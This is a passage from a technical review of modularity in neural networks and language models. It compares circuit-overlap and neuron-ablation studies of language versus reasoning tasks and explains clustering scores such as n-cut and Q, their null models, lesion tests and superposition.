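Overlap counts every shared connection equally, regardless of its importance, so Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness. They ran the model on one task with only another task's circuit intact and calculated how much of the normal performance remained.

This measure did separate the two groups. A language circuit recovered a median of 11% of the performance on another language task, and a functional circuit recovered a median of 14% on another functional task. When circuits from one group were tested on tasks from the other, the medians were 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five language tasks fell together, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from the individual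 numbers that components write to the stream.

Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to connections that matter more. But it can make similar circuits look different. Suppose two tasks share 95 connections, and each uses five more of its own to perform the last step. Neither circuit could complete the other's task, so cross-task faithfulness might be close to zero, although their overlap would be 95 / 105 = 0.90. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the score can also be too high if a circuit happens to leave out components that work against the other task.

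A recovery of 11% is low. The language circuits resemble one another more than they resemble the functional circuits, but none comes close to being a general language system.

### Neurons for 46 tasks

Han and colleagues used more tasks and larger models. They assigned 8 tasks to language, 20 to formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 to physical reasoning and 9 to social reasoning. For example, a model might have to judge whether a rubber duck floats (physical) or how Ali feels after losing a competition (social). The six models had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

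Each problem had an alternative version with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron, and kept the 0.1% that most strongly supported the correct answer. That left 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They measured overlap the same way as Hanna and colleagues, and found an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 229, and two in different domains would share about 58.

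They then took the neurons for one task and overwrote them while the model did another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The results for each domain were:

| | Language | Formal reasoning | Physical reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within the domain | 9.9% | 14.2% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
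| Overlap with other domains | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Points lost in the domain when its own neurons are ablated | 20.4 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| Points lost in other domains when its neurons are ablated | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Points lost in the domain when other domains' neurons are ablated | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where neither comparison of ablation effects was statistically significant. The 20 formal reasoning tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain, so they dominate the headline figure. Weighting each domain equally gives average losses of 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, still a ratio of about eight to one.

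The pattern was similar in all six models, which belong to four families. This is some evidence for universality, at least among models of this size.

In one open-ended example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare an ordinary rubber band with one that had spent days in a hot car. When they set a larger group of language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right but made errors such as "entangment". It drew wrong conclusions about how the band would behave, in intact grammar, when they set the same proportion of physical-reasoning neurons to zero.

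### Could shared vocabulary explain the groups?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. The neurons might therefore group by word meaning, even if the model used the same process for every kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Han and colleagues first repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly on 77% of the language problems but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems. Random guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with at least 3.5 times in every large model. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. They conclude that the division among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks.

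This shows that the method doesn't produce four clear groups from the same prompts in every model. It is weaker evidence about whether the tasks group by vocabulary, because GPT-2 mostly failed to act on the difference between the two versions. Its scores may contain too little information to group the tasks by anything, including the meanings of their words. A larger model could still group them by meaning.

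The second test compared the prompts directly. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, then did the same with each of four measures of text similarity. They scored how well each grouping matched the original domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best text measure, which compares whole sentences by meaning, scored 0.39, and a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12.

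Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their text similarity would predict. The effect was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after controlling for three of the text measures, but only 0.14 after controlling for the one based on sentence meaning, so similar meaning seems to explain part of the pattern. Vocabulary may contribute less than this suggests, because a measure of sentence meaning may also pick up what kind of question a prompt asks. A cleaner test would vary words and reasoning separately. For example, researchers could ask a grammar question and a physics question using the same sentence about a falling glass, then see which other tasks each question shares neurons with.

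### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups made different choices at almost every step:

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10, plus one in reverse | 46 |
| Models | Five, with 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| What they compared | Connections between heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
| How they chose the parts | Enough connections to recover 85% of performance | Top 0.1% of neurons |
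| Overlap between similar tasks | 15% for language, 11% for functional | 12.9% |
| Overlap between different kinds of task | 11% | 3.0% |
| Comparison for chance | Random circuits | Shuffled domain labels |

Overlap between similar tasks is about the same in both studies, but the researchers interpreted it differently because they were asking different questions. Hanna and colleagues considered 15% overlap between language tasks too low for a unified network, while Han and colleagues found 9.9% and counted it as evidence for a language domain. In Han and colleagues' study, language tasks share far more neurons with one another than with reasoning tasks, so language is distinct from reasoning. But it is not unified, because two language tasks with 1,000 neurons each would share only about 180.

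The real disagreement is over how much different kinds of task share, and the threshold for including a part explains some of it. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger sets of neurons:

| Neurons included | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
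| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

With the top 5%, the results are similar to Hanna and colleagues' 15% and 11%. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since one group counted neurons and the other counted connections. Larger sets also overlap more by chance. But Han and colleagues' explanation is that the most influential neurons are the most specialised, and that a looser threshold adds weaker neurons that many tasks share.

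Neither threshold is the correct one. Hanna and colleagues required a circuit to do most of the task by itself, so they had to include components with small effects. Han and colleagues did not test whether the top 0.1% of neurons could do a task without the rest. Their main result therefore describes the neurons with the most influence on the answer, while Hanna and colleagues' result describes something closer to the whole mechanism. The threshold is not the only difference, though, because the ratio was still 2.1 with the top 1% of neurons, a proportion similar to that of many of Hanna and colleagues' circuits.

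The choice of unit could explain some of what remains. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as one component, although it contains thousands of neurons. If arithmetic and grammar use different neurons in the same two MLPs, they share the connection between those MLPs but no neurons. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis on what they call neurons, but these were the individual numbers that each component adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron can add to many of those numbers, so this analysis could still miss a separation between the MLP neurons used for each task.

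Han and colleagues' choice of unit could instead hide components that different domains share. They left out attention heads and scored neurons only at the last position in the prompt. In pythia-1b's agreement circuit, ten of the 18 neurons act earlier, at the subject, and an attention head carries the result forward. If different domains share such earlier steps, this method would not detect the overlap.

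The choice of tasks also matters, because Han and colleagues' domains contain many close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Close variants should overlap heavily, as Hanna and colleagues' two tasks about capitals did. These variants aren't the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues report that arithmetic and code also share substantially more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning do. Still, comparing only clearly different tasks would give a fairer estimate of the overlap within each domain.

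Other work suggests that the answer for language depends on which tasks researchers choose. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that kinds of agreement share many more units with each other than grammatical tasks in general do. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found a localised, shared mechanism for sentences such as "What did Ana buy?", where "what" stands for the missing object of "buy", but no such mechanism for negative polarity items. A study that mostly tests agreement will therefore find a more unified language system than one that mixes agreement with negative polarity and word categories.

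Larger models may also be more modular, or models may become more modular as they get better at the tasks. Some of Hanna and colleagues' models did poorly. OLMo, for example, answered only 42% of the questions about boxes correctly. But in Han and colleagues' results, the separation did not steadily increase with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in a 32-billion-parameter model and 4.3 in the largest. Applying Han and colleagues' method to Hanna and colleagues' models would show whether the separation changes between 8 and 24 billion parameters.

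Finally, the two groups used different chance baselines. Hanna and colleagues compared their results with pairs of circuits whose connections were chosen at random. If each random circuit contained 2% of the network, the expected overlap would be about 1%, so even the 11% overlap between language and functional tasks is far above chance. Han and colleagues instead shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times to see whether arbitrary groups of tasks would look equally separate. This tests whether the domains matter, but not whether they are independent. Two random sets that each contained 0.1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.05%, so even the 3.0% overlap across domains is around 60 times what we would expect by chance.

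### Searching without a list of tasks

Both groups decided in advance which tasks to compare. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead used an algorithm to sort a model's neurons and a varied collection of texts into modules at the same time. They applied it to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm looks for the arrangement with the highest score:

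score = average activation inside the modules × balance of module sizes

The first term is high if the neurons in each module respond strongly to that module's texts. The second penalises very small modules. The algorithm goes through the neurons and then the texts, moves each one to the module that gives the best score, and repeats until nothing moves.

The modules made intuitive sense. When Yu and colleagues asked for ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, one corresponded to programming and another to writing. When they asked for 20, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. They could also identify the category of a new text 82% of the time from the average activity of 15 modules in the largest model, though a standard clustering method reached 79%.

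These results show that groups of neurons respond to different subjects, but not that the groups are "decoupled". The algorithm puts each neuron in exactly one module, which Yu and colleagues describe as a simplification, so the modules can't overlap no matter how the model works. The algorithm also returns as many modules as the researchers request.

The balance term can distort the result further. It is the harmonic mean, across modules, of the number of neurons times the number of texts in each. Small values pull this kind of average down sharply. Splitting 100 neurons and 100 texts into two equal modules gives a balance of 2,500, but putting 90 of each in one module and 10 of each in the other gives only about 198. The algorithm would therefore tend to divide one large system and several small ones into more equal pieces, even if that did not match how the model works.

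The evidence from Yu and colleagues is also limited to selectivity, since they did not report ablating the modules to test what the model needs them for. The modules could still be worth ablating, because they don't depend on the four domains that Han and colleagues took from neuroscience.

### What the ablations establish

Han and colleagues' results meet the cross-over condition. Ablating language neurons lowers scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by about half a point on non-language tasks. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowers scores on other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.0 points. Ablating the neurons of other domains lowers language scores by only 0.4 points on average. A single shared resource is therefore an unlikely explanation.

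They also tested each lesion on tasks other than the one they had used to choose the neurons, so their results don't just reflect a lucky search. Each lesion covered more than a thousand neurons, which makes it less likely that one unusual neuron explains the effect. The evidence for separate circuits is strongest for language. Lesioning the physical-reasoning neurons lowered scores by 16.0 points in their own domain and 4.1 elsewhere, which would also fit a system that serves several domains to different degrees.

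However, the main ablations exaggerate how much the models depend on these neurons, because Han and colleagues patched in activations from the alternative version of the problem, which push the model towards a wrong answer. When they replaced activations with averages in Qwen2.5-32B instead, the loss fell from 19.6 points to 6.2 within language, from 32.9 to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were only about 0.6 points, so the dissociation remained but was much smaller.

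Replacing activations with averages or zeros also addresses an objection to the main test. On an arithmetic problem, the main test replaces the language neurons' activations with their activations on a nearly identical arithmetic problem. If the two sets of activations are the same, the replacement changes nothing, and the model would do arithmetic just as well whether or not it needed those neurons. Averages and zeros do change the activations. When the language neurons were set to zero, scores in other domains fell by only 0.7 points. This is good evidence that other domains don't need the selected language neurons much, at least in this model.

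### What matched pairs leave out

The same objection is harder to answer for the neurons that Han and colleagues did not select. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its attribution score is (3.0 − 3.0) × gradient = 0, the same as for a neuron that does nothing, even if setting it to zero would make the model unable to add. The neuron might help the model detect that it has to give an answer, or keep the residual stream in the range that later components need.

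Hanna and colleagues' method has the same limitation. When they test a circuit, they overwrite everything outside it with activations from the other version of the sentence. Any component that behaves identically on both versions therefore keeps working normally, even though it's outside the circuit. So the method can find shared parts only if they change between versions, as the backbone of MLPs does.

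Both studies may therefore underestimate how much language and reasoning share. This is an inference from how their methods work, and neither study tested it. Suppose grammar and arithmetic each depend on 10,000 neurons, and they share 9,000 that behave the same way on both versions of every problem. A matched-pair method could find only the other 1,000 for each task and show no overlap, although the true overlap was 9,000 / 11,000, or 82%. Ablating either set of 1,000 would impair only the task that depends on it. This double dissociation would be real, but it would come from small specialised parts of a mostly shared system, as Chater warned.

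One of Han and colleagues' results suggests more sharing than the smallest sets show. When they ablated the top 5% of neurons for a task in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 43.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. When they ablated only the top 0.1%, it fell by 18.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. But they also used matched pairs to choose the larger sets, so these figures can't show how much the method misses.

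A direct test would compare each problem with unrelated text of the same length instead of a near-copy. For each task, researchers could search for the smallest set of heads and neurons, at all positions, that preserves performance when activations from the unrelated text replace those of all other components. They could then count how many of these components every task needs, how many only one domain needs, and how many only a single task needs. They should first try the search on a network that performs two tasks with a known overlap, and repeat it with several kinds of replacement. If most components served every domain, language and reasoning would be specialised parts of one largely shared system. Han and colleagues' claim of a modular architecture would be much stronger if most components served only one domain.

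## Clustering metrics: looking for modules in the wiring and in the activity

Like Yu and colleagues, researchers can look for modules without first choosing a list of tasks. One way is to treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and look for groups of nodes with strong edges within each group and weak edges between groups. These groups are evidence about structural modularity if the edges represent the network's weights, and may be evidence about function if the edges represent similarities in what the neurons do.

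### Scoring a split

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, represent a network as a graph, which can be built from the weights without running the network. Each neuron is a node, and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2.

Suppose a graph has six nodes that form two triangles, and a single edge joins one triangle to the other. All seven edges have a strength of 1. The natural split makes each triangle a group, and there are two common ways to score it. The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each group's connections that leave the group:

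n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of edges leaving the group / total strength of edge ends in the group)

Each triangle contains seven edge ends, six from its own three edges and one from the edge that joins the triangles. Only the joining edge leaves the triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. Lower scores are better. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connections that leave it, here 14%.

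The other score is Q, which the physicist Mark Newman helped to introduce. It compares the edges inside each group with the number we would expect by chance:

Q = sum over groups of (share of all edges inside the group − (share of all edge ends in the group)²)

The squared term is the chance that both ends of an edge would be in the group if we paired the ends at random. Each triangle contains three of the seven edges and half of the edge ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. A higher Q is better. If we move the node at one end of the joining edge into the other triangle's group, the n-cut rises to 0.70 and Q falls to 0.12.

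A real network has too many possible splits to check every one, so researchers use an algorithm to search for a good one. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which looks for a split with a low n-cut, given a number of groups the researcher chooses. Researchers who use Q often use the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise Q and determines the number of groups automatically.

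### Why a score needs a null model

These algorithms return a split even if the graph has no natural groups. In a ring of 100 nodes, each joined to its two neighbours, every node is in the same position, so there are no clusters to find. But if we cut the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes, 90 of the 100 edges lie inside an arc, and Q = 0.9 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.8, much higher than the score for the two triangles. Q subtracts the share of edges expected within groups by chance for one particular split, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best of a great many splits.

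A score therefore needs a null model, a randomised network to compare it with. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of the trained network. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the mix of strong and weak weights, so if the original has a lower n-cut, the reason must be how training arranged the weights.

The comparison matters most for pruning, which here removed the weakest 90% of the weights. In MLPs trained to recognise handwritten digits, pruning lowered the average n-cut for 12 groups from 10.02 to 8.88. But the average for shuffled copies also fell, from 10.17 to 9.18, so about six-sevenths of the apparent gain in modularity came from having fewer connections.

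Q's null model fits neural networks badly because it assumes that any two nodes could be joined, whereas a neuron in an ordinary MLP connects only to the layers before and after its own. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to steer an agent around a grid and encouraged them to form separate modules for each direction of movement. The standard Louvain algorithm wrongly split these modules. Soligo and colleagues got better results by merging groups when this made them more isolated from the rest of the network and brought them closer to groups of neurons with correlated activity.

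Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, report another failure. They trained networks on tasks whose structure they knew, and used a version of Q to decide how many groups each layer contained. This method failed when all the units in a layer belonged in one group, or when each belonged in a group of its own. Q itself has trouble with the first case because a single group contains all the edges and all the edge ends, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0 for any network. Any split with a positive score will beat it, and an undivided network will seem to have modules. Patil and colleagues had to add a separate statistical test for these cases.

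### Are trained networks clustered?

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which *Clusterability in Neural Networks* later superseded, reports the first of these experiments. It covers pruned MLPs that classify small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST), or animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each network was split into four groups and compared with 320 shuffled copies:

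| Images | Training | Networks that beat all 320 copies | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | Standard | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

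With standard training, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than every one of their shuffled copies. With dropout, nine of the ten were more clustered than all their copies. Poor learning probably doesn't explain the low clustering under standard training. Those networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, but the dropout networks were no more accurate.

The paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Training did arrange the weights into clusters, but the clusters are barely separate. An n-cut of 1.88 with four groups means that 47% of an average group's connections leave it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies.

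The 2021 results are similarly mixed. Filan and colleagues found that small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were usually no more clustered than their shuffled copies. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably more clustered only with both dropout and pruning. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were all significantly more clustered than their copies, though sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50's n-cut, for example, was 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its copies. The share of connections leaving a group differed by only half a percentage point, which was significant only because the copies hardly varied. The results also depended on the number of groups, and with two groups instead of 12, none of 40 pruned MLPs was significantly clustered.

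The clustering seems to come from learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, but all ten networks that memorised a smaller random set were more clustered than theirs.

It is less clear that the clusters correspond to separate jobs. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to take two pictures side by side and give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could do this by processing each picture separately and then combining the results. The clustering of these networks exceeded that of their copies by a larger margin than it did for networks that always saw two pictures of the same class. But another experiment gave evidence against separate jobs. If a network used different parts for different kinds of image, training it on both digits and pictures of lines should make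 it more clustered than training it on either alone. Instead, the n-cut was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

### Clusters of near-copies

The effect of dropout is surprising, because we might expect a network that often loses neurons to spread each job widely. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) offer an explanation in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 249 small networks to recognise digits and grouped the units in each layer by how similarly they behaved. Dropout greatly raised Q but hardly changed the number of groups. It made the units within each group near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could supply the missing information when another dropped out.

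Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes the weights more clustered. If so, a better score may mean only that the network has more spare copies, which they say has little to do with what people usually mean by a module.

Two units can be similar because the same inputs drive them or because they have the same effect on the output. Lange and colleagues tried four measures of each kind of similarity. Their main result was that measures of the same kind mostly grouped units similarly, but there was little agreement between the two kinds.

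The difference between selectivity and necessity also applies to groups of units. For example, two units might both respond to curved strokes, one as evidence for an 8 and the other against a 1. Grouping them by input would put them together, but grouping them by output might not. A researcher who clusters recorded activity therefore can't assume that each cluster does one job for the rest of the network.

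### Do the clusters do anything?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters with lesions. They removed the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer and measured how far accuracy fell. As a control, they removed 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but the typical cluster often was not. Removing a cluster from VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet, did more harm on average than removing random neurons, but in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 it did less. Clustering can therefore identify groups worth testing, but many of them will not be unusually important.

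Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster work on the same thing. They generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible, and a single image could usually activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons. But removing a cluster, if anything, spread the damage more evenly across classes, such as cats and trucks, than removing random neurons did. The clusters seem to detect related visual features that many classes share, so they are not domain-specific if we treat each class as a domain.

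These networks were only weakly clustered, so perhaps stronger structural modularity would produce clearer specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this by connecting two groups of 100 neurons and giving each group one handwritten digit. The network had to report the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each group needed to know only whether the other digit was odd or even, so it could do most of the task alone.

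Every neuron connected to all the neurons in its own group and to a fraction p of those in the other group, which gives:

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

The highest possible Q is 1 − 1/g for g equal groups, so it is 0.5 here. Even at a Q of 0.35, which corresponds to a p of about 0.18, or about 18 connections from each neuron to the other group, the groups showed little or no specialisation. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, including how well each group's activity revealed its own digit rather than the other one. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups present.

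Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with smaller groups and revised measures, one of which involved ablation. Specialisation also depended on things that Q doesn't measure. For example, when both groups received both digits, they tended to specialise only if neither had enough neurons to recognise two digits alone. Results from these toy networks can't establish how often high structural modularity occurs without specialisation, but they show that it can. A researcher who finds a high Q therefore still has to test what the groups do.

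The opposite mismatch also occurs. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a task with two independent halves, in which two outputs depended only on two of the inputs and the other two outputs only on the other two inputs. The networks learned the task perfectly, but in those with two or three hidden layers, the connections from each input to the irrelevant outputs were not clearly weaker than those to the relevant ones. The separation appeared in the wiring only after pruning. In pruned networks that classified two digits at once, Patil and colleagues found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

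In a larger network, pruning may change the wiring without simplifying the computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer, which classifies images using attention heads and MLPs like those of a language model. The original network's n-cut was 0.27 lower than that of shuffled copies. This gap grew to 0.54 when Zhang removed 70% of the weights, and to 1.03 at 90%. Zhang then found a circuit for the network's decisions about each of 100 classes.

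The pruned networks' circuits were no smaller than the original networks' circuits, and no less shared between classes. The original circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and those of the main pruned networks were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. To check that the circuits mattered, Zhang restored some of the removed weights. Restoring weights inside a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. This is strong evidence that greater structural modularity does not by itself make a network use more separate parts for different decisions.

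### Looking for function directly

Clusterability in the weights is thus a poor guide to what a network's parts do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues looked for functional modules without clustering. They froze a trained network's weights and trained an on-off switch for each one, with pressure to switch off any weight that a chosen subtask did not need. The remaining weights form a candidate module for that subtask. To test whether the module serves only that subtask, they inverted the switches, removing the module and keeping everything else. If the network then fails at that subtask but can still do another, the module is dedicated to the first subtask, as far as these two can show.

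Béna and Goodman, who used a version of this method, point out that it can find a working subnetwork even among random weights, so it may create an ability rather than reveal one. The subnetworks they found in trained networks worked substantially better than those from random weights.

Csordás and colleagues found that networks develop specialised weights but seldom reuse them when they need the same function again. A network that has to add two pairs of numbers, for instance, may learn addition twice. Patil and colleagues attribute this to each input arriving through its own fixed connections, so that weights that process one pair can't easily process another. Each copy would be specialised for a position in the input, and neither would be a general module for addition.

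A transformer has less of this problem, because it applies the same weights at every position in the text. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues, which identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition. The model uses these neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The finding that small networks show little reuse therefore doesn't carry over straightforwardly to language models.

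### Clusters in language models

Filan and colleagues' graph has edges only between adjacent layers, but the residual stream lets any component of a transformer feed any later one, so researchers have to decide what counts as an edge. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two attention heads in GPT-2 small if there is an identified channel through which they communicate. The Louvain algorithm divided 133 of the 144 heads into five groups, with a Q of 0.283. Each time it ran from a new random start, it put all five "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns in a text, in one group. Two of the three heads known for copying the right name in the Alice and Bob task also shared a group every time, but the third never joined them.

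Repeated runs mostly produced the same groups, so the algorithm is fairly stable on this graph. But as the ring shows, a score of 0.283 can't establish that the heads are more clustered than chance, even if the groups are stable. To test that, we would need to compare the graph with others that have the same number of links placed at random. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity appears during training in the weights of a new kind of language model. The change during training is informative, but a comparison with shuffled weights would show whether it comes from the arrangement of the weights or only from their sizes.

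*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) used a stricter comparison to test whether the neurons that language models use for rare words form a cluster. It compared their modularity with that of 100 random groups of the same size and found no clustering. One of its two scores also accounted for signs, by calculating Q separately for positive and negative links and subtracting the second from the first, to avoid grouping neurons with opposing activity together.

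Other researchers cluster the features found by sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that features that tend to be active in the same documents also lie near one another in activation space, forming "lobes". *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups features that repeatedly play the same role in different circuits. One of these groups helps recognise an opening bracket. The lobes are evidence of selectivity, while the second method gets closer to function because its circuits come from estimates of what affects the output.

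Shilov and colleagues went furthest in combining clustering with causal tests. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on about ten million short texts and used gradients to pick the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prediction. They connected two neurons in a graph if both were picked for the same text much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This comparison serves as a null model, correcting for neurons that are influential everywhere and so often appear together by chance.

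An algorithm then found thousands of groups, which Shilov and colleagues call communities. One contains six neurons in six layers and makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Setting those neurons to zero changed the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

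They also ran the reverse test, removing all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except these six and four that are influential almost everywhere. The predictions hardly changed. Both tests left the attention heads and all other layers intact, so the six neurons are sufficient only for what the MLPs in those layers contribute.

The community is also highly redundant. Removing any one of its neurons made almost no difference, although one of them could perform most of the community's function alone. Shilov and colleagues compare this redundancy to voting. Lange and colleagues found similar near-copies, but here the neurons' shared function has been identified.

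The group seems dedicated to that job. It was both necessary and sufficient on 20,339 texts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an". But the count would exclude texts where the model needed the group together with many other neurons for another purpose, because the group alone would not be sufficient.

Most of the communities do something equally small. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% make particular words more or less likely. Only 2.9% concern grammar, though they account for 15.3% of the texts that the classified communities explain. For 10.3% of new texts, some community passed the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For the rest, the model may spread the computation over more neurons, or the method may have missed the right group. The method analyzed only the last position in each text, and each run of the algorithm had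 to assign every neuron to exactly one community.

Clustering neurons also misses any module that consists of directions spread over many neurons. In Saha and colleagues' vision networks, modularity scores rose sharply when the method could rotate a layer's activations instead of only reordering its neurons.

We can learn little about language models from the early scores, because they came from small image classifiers and a different kind of graph. The gap between wiring and function does carry over at least to transformers, since Zhang found it in one. Shilov and colleagues showed that clustering can find real functional groups in a language model if the graph is based on influence over predictions and the clusters are then tested by ablation. But they considered only communities of up to 128 neurons, so their results don't show whether the model also has larger modules, on the scale of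 the 1,310 or so units that AlKhamissi and colleagues called a language network.

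## Neurons or subspaces: the level at which a module is sought

Whether a network has modules can depend on what we are willing to count as a part. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, a and b, with two neurons:

neuron 1 = (a + b) / √2

neuron 2 = (a − b) / √2

Later layers can recover *a* by adding the two activations and dividing by √2, and *b* by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activations are 2.83 and 1.41. If we set neuron 1 to zero, later layers recover 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*. If we set neuron 2 to zero, they recover 2 for both. Either ablation changes both recovered values, so a researcher who ablates single neurons will find no modules.

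We can also plot the two activations on a graph, with one neuron on each axis. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures a and the other measures b. Removing the direction for a changes the activations to 0.71 and −0.71, from which later layers get 0 for a and the correct value, 1, for b. Each quantity has its own subspace, here a single direction, and we can remove either one without changing the other, so the network is perfectly modular by the second test even though it is not modular at all by the first.

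### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of the things a task involves, as both neurons in the example do. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

Superposition is one proposed explanation for such neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with 120 degrees between each pair. If we remove the direction of one feature, each of the others loses a quarter of its strength. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so features interfere with each other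 much less. If two features are 87 degrees apart, removing the direction of one weakens the other by only about 0.3%.

Neither mixed selectivity nor superposition makes a network non-modular. The two neurons above have mixed selectivity but no superposition, since they represent two quantities in two dimensions. A network could also store a thousand grammar features in one set of 100 dimensions and a thousand arithmetic features in another. That network would have a lot of superposition, but we could still remove grammar and leave arithmetic intact. Saha and colleagues make the general point that superposition and mixed selectivity concern how a network stores features, while modularity concerns whether we can disrupt one computation without disrupting another.

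This is another way in which a stroke could fail to reveal that two functions are separate, since it destroys cells and not directions.

### Three levels of separation

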